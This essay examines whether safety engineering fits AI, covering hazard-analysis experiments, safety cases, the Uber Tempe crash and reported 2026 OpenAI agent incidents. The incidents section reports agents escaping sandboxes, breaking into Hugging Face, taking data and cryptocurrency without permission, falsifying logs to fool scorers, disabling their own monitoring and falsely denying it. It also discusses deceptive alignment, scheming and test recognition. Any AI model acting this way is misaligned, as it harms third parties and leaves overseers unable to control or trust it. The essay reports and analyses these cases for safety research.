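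Experts who don't know which method a team used should judge whether each hazard on its list is real and how serious it is, because a team could win a simple count by writing down everything it could think of. Better still, the researchers could hide known flaws in the system beforehand and count how many each team finds.

The test would need a fair number of teams, because some analysts are better than others whatever method they use. For two methods, the number of teams per method is roughly

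n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between teams using the same method and Δ is the difference the researchers hope to detect. (The other numbers give them an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.) Suppose the system contains 20 hidden flaws. Teams using the usual approach find 8 on average, teams using STPA find 12, and σ is 4. Then n is about 16. With three methods, two people per team and 40 hours each, the experiment would take 3,840 hours of work, more than 50 times as long as the six analyses of image generators.

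Having each team use two methods would save money, but what a team learned from the first would influence its result with the second. Teams could reduce this effect by analysing a different system with each method.

The researchers could also use the overlap between lists to estimate how many hazards everyone had missed. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose an STPA team finds 30 real hazards, an FMEA team finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about

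N = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Together the teams found 38 hazards, so about 12 would remain. But both teams would tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the number remaining would probably be higher.

Finding more hazards is useful only if somebody uses them to make the system safer. The developer should therefore agree in advance to record which findings were new to it, what it changed and how much each change cost. The researchers could then test the system again, or follow it in use for a year and count the incidents.

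A company that didn't want to pay for all this could start with the pilot that Mylius proposes. One or two people would apply STPA to a single danger, compare the results with what the company already knew, fix what they could, and repeat the analysis. The company would learn whether they had found anything worth fixing but, without a control group, not whether STPA was better than giving the same people the same time to think.

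## Safety cases for frontier models compared with those of older industries

Engineers use hazard analysis to list what could go wrong with a system, and a safety case to argue that the system is acceptably safe despite those hazards. AI companies have borrowed safety cases more openly than any other tool of safety engineering. They kept the name, and the researchers who introduced the idea to AI justified it by pointing to nuclear power and aviation. Safety cases are therefore a good test of how much of a safety engineering method carries over to AI.

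### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a set of test results, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave out.

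Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent wants to convince its insurer that the agent is safe enough. Its main claim might be that the agent is acceptably safe to pay this company's bills, up to £5,000 at a time, under the finance manager's supervision. The company argues that this is true if it has controlled every hazard in its hazard analysis, and it makes a smaller claim about each hazard, such as that the agent will not pay money the company doesn't owe. As evidence for that smaller claim, it offers the records of a test on 3,000 invoices, in which the agent paid none of the 200 forgeries.

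To support the claim with the records, the company also has to argue that the test invoices resemble real ones, that the agent behaves the same way outside a test, and that the company is still using the version it tested. Once the company writes these steps down, the insurer can challenge them, for example by objecting that a fraudster who knows the company's suppliers might produce much better forgeries than the testers did.

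Many engineers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly described in a 1999 thesis at the University of York. In this notation, claims are "goals", arguments are "strategies" and evidence is "solutions". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

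A large safety case can be weaker than it looks, because doubts add up. If the main claim follows from *n* smaller claims, and someone has confidence pᵢ in each, their confidence in the main claim should be at least

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

If a safety case depends on three smaller claims, each held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. With ten such claims, it could be as low as 50%. Engineers disagree about whether to use such numbers. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument can give implausible results.

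### From British reactors to frontier models

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, regulations introduced in 1992 required offshore oil companies to write them. Car makers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings now use them too.

Regulators who rely on safety cases set goals and leave companies to show how they will meet them. A prescriptive rule might require a relief valve of a certain size on every pressure vessel. Under a goal-setting rule, the company has to explain why its vessel won't burst, and its answer might not involve a relief valve. This suits technology that changes quickly, since regulators don't have to rewrite the rules for each new design.

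Two papers from 2024 brought the idea to frontier AI. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues proposed that a developer should argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a limited "deployment window". They defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They described four kinds of argument that the developer might use:

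| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | It might be able to, but the safeguards around it would prevent this |
| Trustworthiness | It could get past the safeguards, but it won't try |
| Deference | Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe |

A developer can support an argument from inability by testing what the system can do, but the argument no longer holds once the system becomes capable enough. The arguments lower in the table still apply to more capable systems but are much harder to support. Nobody has a reliable test for trustworthiness, partly because some systems can tell when they are being tested.

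The other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), focuses more on how companies and governments could use safety cases. It recommends that companies set up ways to produce and review them, and that governments consider using them to check whether companies comply with future regulations. Buhl and colleagues also admitted that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

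Researchers at what is now the UK AI Security Institute have tried to make this clearer. The institute made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024 and helped produce several templates and sketches. Mylius used STPA to re-examine one of the sketches, which covers an AI agent inside a company that doesn't fully trust it. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the institute listed the remaining open problems, such as what a safety case's main claim should be and which notation to use.

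### Who uses safety cases in late 2026

OpenAI has made the most detailed public commitments. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be full safety cases. The company called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

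Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a safety case covers the training that shapes a model's goals, the sandbox that contains the model and the monitoring of the model. After the training team writes the case, a colleague looks for holes in it and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report". The team must respond, and then senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run. The guidelines also require a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the case. These details come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) on a Chinese financial news site. Bu reported that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

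OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, extends the approach beyond training. It introduces safety cases alongside reviews a model must pass before staff can use it and again before the public can. It also describes safeguards that could be evidence for an argument from control. For example, frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

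A nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, whereas OpenAI's reviewers all work for OpenAI. The guidelines partly compensate by giving auditors enough access to check the safety case, but the guidelines still depend on staff who feel free to object. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had acted within the company's norms and that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Their letter gives only one side of the dispute, but if they are right about the effect on staff, OpenAI would have more difficulty finding people willing to write a harsh dissent report.

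Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes safety cases. In 2025, the company said it would review one before releasing any model that had reached certain dangerous levels of capability, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic's position is less clear. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Anthropic's earlier promise to develop an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, which is effectively a safety case. In later policy updates, Anthropic refers to "Risk Reports". The change of name may matter, because a company can report on a risk without claiming that it is acceptable.

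### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan found missing

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared AI safety cases with the practice of older industries. They listed 13 documents from AI companies, research organisations and the UK institute, and noted that none of the research had been formally peer reviewed. In their view, the research uses the name and basic idea of a safety case but leaves out much of the method.

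Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers bring in safety cases too late. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and they revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine by firing birds into it, but it is safe mainly because of how they designed it. A manufacturer that built an engine without much thought for safety would struggle to persuade a regulator that it was safe because it hadn't failed in tests.

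An AI developer's safety case for the whole life of a model might begin with the choice of architecture. Some designs could make a model more capable but hide its reasoning from the people who monitor it, and managers should weigh that risk before anyone builds the model. The case would then cover the training data, later training, release, monitoring and retirement.

This criticism is fair to most, but not all, of the early work. Clymer and colleagues said that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the rest of a system's life. Hilton and colleagues also considered development, but suggested separate cases for parts of it, such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's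 culture matter only for weak systems, and reply that a careful organisation matters even more for a more capable system.

OpenAI's September guidelines, published after this criticism, partly address it because they apply to training runs rather than to the release of a finished model. But they cover only reinforcement learning, which usually begins after developers have chosen the architecture and trained the underlying model.

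The other errors Feakins and colleagues found vary in importance. In a template for arguing that a model can't help with new kinds of cyberattack, one claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The bill-paying company would make the same mistake if it gave its insurer only the 3,000 test results. This would be easy to repair, because the template breaks its main claim into smaller ones and links them to test tasks.

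They also found misused sources. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, although regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues also recommended that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report repeated this recommendation. But risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This historical mistake doesn't show that the recommendation is bad, and OpenAI's dissent report looks very much like a risk case.

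Feakins and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these differences. They set out the reasoning behind AI safety cases roughly like this:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Techniques from those industries can carry over to frontier AI.
3. Therefore, AI developers should use safety cases.

If developers don't adopt any of the techniques, neither the second step nor the success of nuclear engineers supports the conclusion. A company that merely relabelled its test results a "safety case" couldn't cite the nuclear industry's safety record as evidence that its own models are safe.

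The reasoning is sound but applies only in part, because AI researchers have carried over some techniques. Feakins and colleagues themselves say that every document on their list draws in some way on safety-critical methods or literature. An AI safety case might also be useful for reasons unrelated to nuclear power, such as making a developer write down its assumptions. And the first step of the reasoning has a gap, since an industry can use a method for decades without knowing whether it works.

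### An example with two hazardous events

Feakins and colleagues sketched a safety case for a frontier model in Goal Structuring Notation to show what they want instead. Its main goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below that are two hazardous events. One is that the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while hiding different goals.

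For each event, the sketch argues that developers have controlled the danger during development, at deployment and afterwards. Each goal needs its own evidence, which the sketch takes from existing research. For weapons, the evidence includes studies of removing dangerous material from the training data and of classifiers that block harmful requests and answers. For deceptive alignment, it includes studies of monitoring, automated auditing and training against scheming.

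The risk assessment behind such a case follows the same order as for the chemical reactor, from removing hazards to accepting the remaining risk. In the weapons example, a model learns about weapons from training data too large for anyone to remove every relevant passage. The developers therefore train the model on people's ratings so that it refuses dangerous requests. This doesn't always work, so they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

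Feakins and colleagues then say that the person responsible may choose to accept some extra sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a side effect of training on ratings. It is odd to stop there, because sycophancy is a new risk created by the remedy, and the risk that somebody has to accept is that the model still helps to make a weapon. Both remedies also work by training the model to refuse, so someone who stole the model and retrained it might undo both at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

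Research on a technique shows that it can work, but a real safety case would need results from the particular model. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research that deliberative alignment cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A developer who wanted to use those rates would have to argue that the model hadn't simply become better at recognising tests. The sketch also covers only two of many possible hazardous events, so even perfect evidence for both wouldn't establish its main goal.

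Human extinction causes a further problem because, as Feakins and colleagues note, its severity would seem to be infinite. They think the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the difficulty. Under this principle, a company must keep making a system safer until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. It can refuse a measure only if

C > g × Δp × V

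where C is the cost, Δp is the reduction in the probability of the accident, V is the value of avoiding it, and g is a number greater than 1 that tilts the decision towards safety.

But if V is infinite, no cost is ever too high, so the principle doesn't help. A finite V can also justify enormous spending. British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million. At that rate, the lives of eight billion people are worth £16,000 trillion, and a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £16 billion, even before the principle's extra weight on safety is applied. A developer that believed its models carried such a risk could hardly ever say it had done enough. In practice, the harder problem is that nobody knows how to estimate Δp.

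### Does the old logic fit AI?

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to work more like other engineers. Lee and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. They accept that traditional safety cases can deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in how people use a system, but they think AI differs in three important ways.

Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will affect an engine before building it, but an AI developer who filters the training data can't calculate what the model will fail to learn.

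Developers also often have no correct answer to test an AI system against. Lee and colleagues studied a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Experts disagree about how good a tender is, so the developer may have to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software that did the job before, although nobody formally certified those either. If the old process favoured large firms, a system that favoured them equally would meet this standard.

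The last difference is that the owner of an AI system may not control the model inside it. If the supplier updates the language model in the bill-paying agent, the company's 3,000 test results describe a model it no longer uses. The company's evidence about the separate guard on large payments would still be valid. This is a reason to rest a safety case on simple parts that the owner controls, wherever they can do the job.

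Lee and colleagues respond with reusable templates, including patterns for comparing a system with an existing one and for updating a case when a model changes. They want to link claims to live measurements so that developers can see when new results undermine an old argument.

The two groups disagree less than it first seems. Feakins and colleagues also want a safety case to change throughout a system's life, and they expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI. The groups differ over how much developers can settle before they test a model. Lee and colleagues have the better argument for the most capable models, where early decisions limit some dangers but don't determine what the model will do. A safety case for such a model has to rely more on testing than one for an engine does, which makes it more worrying when the model can recognise a test. Developers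 still need to think about safety before there is anything to test.

### Paper safety and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues' summary of his 2025 essay, he believes safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to show that a model is safe has a reason to overlook signs that it isn't, while a person estimating the danger can report that it is high.

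Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that the fault Greenblatt found is in the AI version. But safety engineers have made the same objection to safety cases in older industries. Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion, and that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

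The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The contractor left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence accepted the case. Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for documents that give an appearance of safety without making anything safer.

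The Nimrod safety case had a worse form of the fault that Feakins and colleagues find in AI safety cases. Engineers wrote it decades after others had designed the aircraft, when everyone expected it to conclude that the aircraft was safe. An AI company that writes its first safety case a few weeks before a planned release is in a similar position.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases, but he recommended shorter documents written by people who knew the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" to make the writers think about danger, a proposal the Ministry later rejected. Greenblatt's preference for risk reports is therefore close to the advice of the judge-led safety inquiries that Feakins and colleagues rely on when they warn about paper safety.

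### Have safety cases prevented accidents?

Nobody has clearly shown that safety cases have made industries safer. British offshore oil has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it adopted them, but the industry also got a new regulator and better equipment at about the same time. Regulators can't easily test the effect by requiring safety cases for only half of a country's reactors.

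Disasters are so rare that even good records are hard to interpret. Suppose a type of plant averages one major accident per 1,000 years of operation, and safety cases would halve that rate. Fifty plants operating for 20 years give 1,000 plant-years. The chance of no major accident in that time is about 37% without safety cases and 61% with them, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the safety cases had worked.

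Most of the evidence for the value of safety cases comes from the people who use them. Engineers often say that writing a safety case made them notice a gap or ask a question they would otherwise have missed, which is plausible but hard to check. In 2017, Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander used the term "probative blindness" for the opposite danger, that safety work can make people more confident than the information it produces can justify.

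AI developers could learn faster than the nuclear industry did, because they start training runs far more often than anyone builds a reactor. OpenAI's guidelines already call for a written dissent, a response from the training team and a decision by named reviewers. The company could publish how often a dissent led to a change and how often a veto stopped a run. Those figures wouldn't prove that the changes prevented harm, but if dozens of safety cases went through without changing any decision, outsiders would have good reason to suspect paper safety.

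## What accidents involving AI systems show

If the ideas of safety engineering apply to AI, they should explain what went wrong when an AI system did harm. The best-documented case is the Uber crash that Raji and Dobbe discussed, in which a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The agents that OpenAI reported misbehaving in 2026 are a harder case, because some of them weakened the safeguards meant to catch them.

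### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, took 20 months to investigate the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, and the car was approaching at about 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software then kept changing its classification of her.

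| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
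| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was walking steadily across the road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before braking in such emergencies, so that the software could check the danger or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

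A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. It was then about 50 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up. When the car was 1.2 seconds from impact, it was only about 22 metres away, and the same braking would still have left it travelling at about 35 mph when it hit her. The failure to predict her path therefore mattered more than the one-second delay.

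Uber's limits mattered too. The police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. From 19.3 metres per second, its speed when the delay began, it could have stopped in

d = v² / 2a = 19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 metres

This ignores the time the brakes take to respond, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

### What a better model would not have fixed

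Someone who looked only at the model would conclude that it needed to track people better. Uber did change the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. According to Fortune (2019), the company said the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Correcting the software would repair the fault behind this crash. But Uber was testing the car because its software still made mistakes, and the next one might have been different. The NTSB therefore asked what would protect people when the software failed.

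Uber's self-driving test car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber relied on the operator to intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Engineers would recognise this as close to a common-cause failure, because Uber had replaced several safeguards with one person's attention.

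Her distraction was also predictable. People who supervise a machine tend to stop watching it when they rarely have to intervene, which the NTSB calls "automation complacency". Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which made it more dangerous that managers failed to check on them. Fortune reported that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

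Neither the state nor the federal government made up for this failure by the company. Arizona allowed tests without examining developers' safety plans, and it still had no process for examining them when the NTSB published its report. The federal government asked developers for safety assessments but did not require them.

Restricting the car to an operational design domain would not have prevented the crash either. The car was driving within the speed limit on a route Uber had mapped and approved, and Uber allowed testing at night.

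Besides Uber's failings, the NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. It gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause but addressed all its recommendations to organisations, including one that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. Safety engineers would have little trouble explaining this accident with existing ideas.

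### Six lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same is true of AI accidents in general. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart, and the paper argues that no score makes a model safe by itself. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry.

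The paper draws six "unlearned lessons" from disasters in several industries. The table compares them with the NTSB's findings on Tempe.

| Lesson | Examples in the paper | Does it fit Tempe? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Yes. Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's known limits |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | The findings don't say |
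| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl, the submarine USS *Scorpion* | The findings don't say |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | The findings don't say |
| Safe components don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Partly. No sensor or system reported a fault, but the software misjudged Herzberg's path |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Air France flight 447, Chernobyl, Uber | Yes. One operator had to make up for the software's limits |

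Kroll and colleagues call the Uber operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. The term fits her less well than it would fit someone who had no real chance to prevent the accident.

Their account of Chernobyl is also too simple. They write that investigators found no instance of the operators departing from procedure. In 1992 an international group of nuclear safety experts shifted much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design, but it still found that the operators had departed from the test programme.

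A bigger weakness is that nearly all the organisations in the comparison had a disaster. If most technology companies rush, finding a rush before every disaster is weak evidence that rushing caused the disasters. Researchers would need to study similar organisations that rushed and had no accident. The paper does offer one contrast, the teams that keep large websites running. Their managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept, and engineers can delay new features if a service exceeds it. An AI company could make a similar commitment about safety before it has a product to launch.

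Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI needs an entirely new concept of safety. But they leave open whether STAMP, Leveson's accident model and the basis of STPA, will work for AI. They ask whether its tools must change for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures. They also ask whether engineering language would leave out much of what matters about social and ethical harms. Finally, they ask how to stop people from treating a completed analysis as proof of safety.

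They do not consider what happens when a component acts against its own safeguards. They also do not treat AI as a source of danger in itself, because they think this distracts from how particular systems cause harm. But OpenAI's incidents happened in particular systems.

### OpenAI's 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped environments meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Much of this was an attempt to cheat on the tests.

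OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

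OpenAI then set up a public page for such cases. By mid-October it listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had also reported agents escaping from test environments.

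Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are the most relevant to safety engineering. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says both agents were doing routine coding work. One had been told not to send messages while searching a workplace chat, and later treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring to match an example. It then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

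OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

### Ordinary failures, or agents acting against their safeguards?

On one reading, these are familiar failures of instruction, permission and oversight. An order about chat messages was vague enough to be misapplied, and an agent making a repair could silence the security team's alerts. Hendrycks's principle of least privilege would have ruled out that ability. OpenAI had begun to adopt safety cases for training by then, but these agents were doing everyday work inside the company.

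Much of the July incident also looks familiar. Of the 898 test tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. OpenAI had given agents problems that were often impossible and had not taught them to stop. Staff noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to a related outage in July did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests.

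On the other reading, the agents' own behaviour is the main problem. In both October cases, the agents considered whether to keep the monitoring before they weakened it. A vague instruction doesn't explain the false denial either, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. In July, agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were apparently trying to fool an automatic scorer, not to escape human control, but an agent could use the same skill for either.

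METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, many of them from early 2026. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence.

The blogger thezvi defends the second reading in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, when discussing another OpenAI disclosure. He considers better monitoring a good extra layer of defence, but thinks an agent that gets round restrictions to finish a task shows "the most classic alignment failure of all".

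OpenAI could test the two readings by comparing how often agents doing the same kind of job wrongly remove monitoring and how often they wrongly remove similar software that has no safety purpose. If both rates were 1%, carelessness would be the better explanation. If the rate were 5% for monitoring and 1% for the other software, something about the monitoring would have to account for the difference. The company should use records of real work as well as tests, since models may recognise a test.

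The readings are also compatible, because an ordinary fault in training could have produced agents unusually willing to get around restrictions. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who argues that automatic graders had probably rewarded successful cheating because they failed to detect it. In Leveson's terms, such graders are controllers with poor feedback. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one training run and that the training then reinforced it.

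Safety engineering can therefore explain much of how safeguards failed to stop the harm, and perhaps where the model's harmful tendency came from. But it doesn't give engineers a way to predict what a model will learn from a given reward, or to check whether retraining has removed a bad tendency or only hidden it, which are questions for alignment research.

On either reading, engineers would put the monitoring beyond the agents' reach. That might have been enough in October, but it would have been harder to do in July, when the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

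### The limits of accident evidence

Few AI accidents get an investigation like the one in Tempe. The NTSB has a legal duty to investigate transport accidents, and it chooses what to examine. METR's report, by contrast, is based on six days that three people spent at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators used AI agents to read most of the material because there was too much for three people.

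METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an accident investigator is still in a weaker position if they need the company's permission to come back.

Companies also choose what to disclose. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI acknowledged only after outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had been almost unused for a decade. When OpenAI did report incidents, it often found or disclosed them months after they happened.

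Differences in reporting make comparisons between companies unreliable. Of the 24 incidents that METR's catalogue takes from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI, largely because Anthropic's reports on its models described more of them. Suppose agents at two companies each misbehave 100 times in a million jobs. If one company catches and publishes 80 cases and the other 10, the more careful company will look eight times as dangerous.

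Better records would help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what companies should put in incident reports and what they should keep for investigators, including agents' written reasoning where it could reveal a cause. Companies would also have to publish how many jobs their agents did, because 19 incidents in a thousand jobs would be a far higher rate than 19 in a billion.

Hindsight affects even a thorough investigation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved that monitoring using knowledge from the incident, which would not have been available for any monitor in July. Uber's claim about its new braking software has the same weakness.

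Accident records provide the least evidence about the worst possible accidents. Kroll and colleagues point out that a problem proves a system can fail, but an absence of problems doesn't prove it is safe. The record of human extinctions is bound to be empty, whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten, because nobody would survive to record one.
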